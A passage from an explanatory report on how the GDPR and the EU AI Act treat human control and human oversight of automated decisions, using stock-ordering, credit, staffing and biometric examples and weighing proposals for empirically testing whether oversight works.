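| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Read some low-ranked applications before rejecting them |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 compares an applicant with the others and is not an 80% chance of success |
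| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the software ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt automatic rejections without losing any applications |

Article 14 uses "human oversight" more broadly than the default-based definition does. Its item on automation bias specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, which is human control under that definition. The article also allows decisions to take effect automatically if someone can override or reverse them. A company could therefore comply with either role.

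Under European law, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to reject its output "in any particular situation". Participants in Mode C of the inventory game could not replace or stop an order. If the game had been a high-risk system, Mode C would probably have needed an override and a stop button.

These requirements concern what people can do, which doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. The participants in Zurich could change every prediction, but they corrected the worst ones less often than the others.

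Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The match has no consequences without their confirmation, so this is human control even though it appears in an article on human oversight.

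The word "separately" matters because the second check catches more errors when it doesn't rely on the first. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second person copies the first. The rule has a large exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate.

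Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts the GDPR and the AI Act with EU rules for online platforms. Requiring human review on a platform implies that every earlier step may be automatic, whereas the GDPR and the AI Act explicitly exclude some kinds of automation, so some tasks must stay under human control. The AI Act's two-person check fits this description well, but the rest of Article 14 fits it less well because it lets companies automate a decision if people can still intervene.

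None of these duties applied yet in October 2026. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules will apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those integrated into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date, which replaced 2 August 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

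### A stock order, a loan and a rota

The water shop's order for 50 crates has no legal or similarly significant effect on an individual, so Article 22 does not prevent the shop from letting software place the order alone. Stock ordering is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act either. A system can be high-risk because it acts as a safety component, but the AI Omnibus clarifies that systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, service efficiency or performance optimization are not safety components. For most of the decisions in the inventory and pricing studies, the choice between control, oversight and full delegation is therefore a commercial one.

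That could change if ordering software starts to evaluate people. Suppose a greengrocer buys strawberries from self-employed growers, and its software stops ordering from anyone whose reliability score falls below a threshold. The GDPR lists reliability among the personal aspects that automated profiling can evaluate. A grower who sold most of her crop to the shop would lose much of her income, so Article 22 might apply to the decision to drop her.

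A credit decision is more likely to fall under both laws. Suppose a furniture shop's software automatically refuses applications to pay in instalments, and a manager has a day to reverse each refusal. She has oversight, but the refusals that nobody examines are probably based solely on automated processing, so the shop needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If she had to approve every refusal before it took effect, she would have human control, but the decisions might still fall under Article 22 if she nearly always followed the score. If the software counts as high-risk, then from December 2027 its maker must also design it so that she can understand, override and stop it.

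How European law treats staffing software depends on what the software does. A program that calculates that Saturday needs six people forecasts demand, much like a program that orders water. If it also uses each employee's sales per hour to choose who works, it evaluates their performance. Losing one shift would probably not be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a lasting cut in someone's hours might be. The AI Act's high-risk uses include employment, so its Article 14 may apply as well.

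### Proposals to test human oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of a system's errors people must catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum reported in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that standards to guide compliance testing were still in development. Standards for high-risk systems were still behind schedule in July 2026, according to the AI Omnibus.

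While the AI Act was still a proposal, Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, recommended changes that are summarized in ZEW's *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*. They include revising Article 14 to recognize that oversight can fail and adding empirical tests to the Act. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes the same case in more detail, proposing mandatory randomized controlled trials within the conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The trials would check whether people can use a system's good advice and ignore or correct its bad advice. Under the proposal, a system with biases that oversight could not prevent should not be used in its existing form.

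The article cites an experiment by its author and colleagues in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. The article gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. Because the experiment concerned recommendations, it is better evidence about human control than about people watching decisions that take effect automatically.

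The article's example of that second situation is the 2018 accident in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had the power to intervene but almost no time to use it. A test of the whole arrangement could have revealed this problem, which a list of the operator's powers would not show.

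The inventory game's result was more encouraging, since participants in Mode B improved on the LLM's orders. Knowing that a person had the final say would not have been enough to predict both results. This is a good reason to test each application.

### The case against mandatory tests

The time that testing takes is a serious objection to it, especially when errors are rare. Suppose the software's maker wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the maker needs about 385 wrong refusals for each version of the screen, or 770 in total. If 2% of refusals are wrong, reviewers have to examine 38,500 refusals. At five minutes each, that takes about 3,200 hours, and the maker might have to repeat the test after a major update.

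The maker could cut this to about 320 hours by using a set of cases in which 20% of refusals are wrong. But reviewers who find a mistake in one case in five will probably stay more alert than staff who see one in 50, so the shorter test could make oversight look better than it is.

Laboratory tests may mislead in either direction. Participants often have no experience of the job and no information beyond what the system has, while a loan officer can telephone an applicant to learn more. But the loan officer may also have a long queue and a manager who wants it cleared by the end of the day.

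Workplace trials avoid some of these problems. Zalando and the car-parts retailer both applied people's overrides in some randomly chosen cases and ignored them in others. With loans or jobs, however, ignoring an override could mean knowingly leaving someone with a wrong refusal. Testing reviewers on past applications would harm nobody, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could count only the mistakes it can verify, such as a wrong income figure.

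A lender could instead add fictitious applications with known mistakes to the reviewers' ordinary work, perhaps one in every 100. Reviewing 770 of them would take only about 64 extra hours, and reviewers would be under their normal pressure. But a lender can do this only once the system is in use, while the proposed trials are meant to show beforehand whether anyone should use it.
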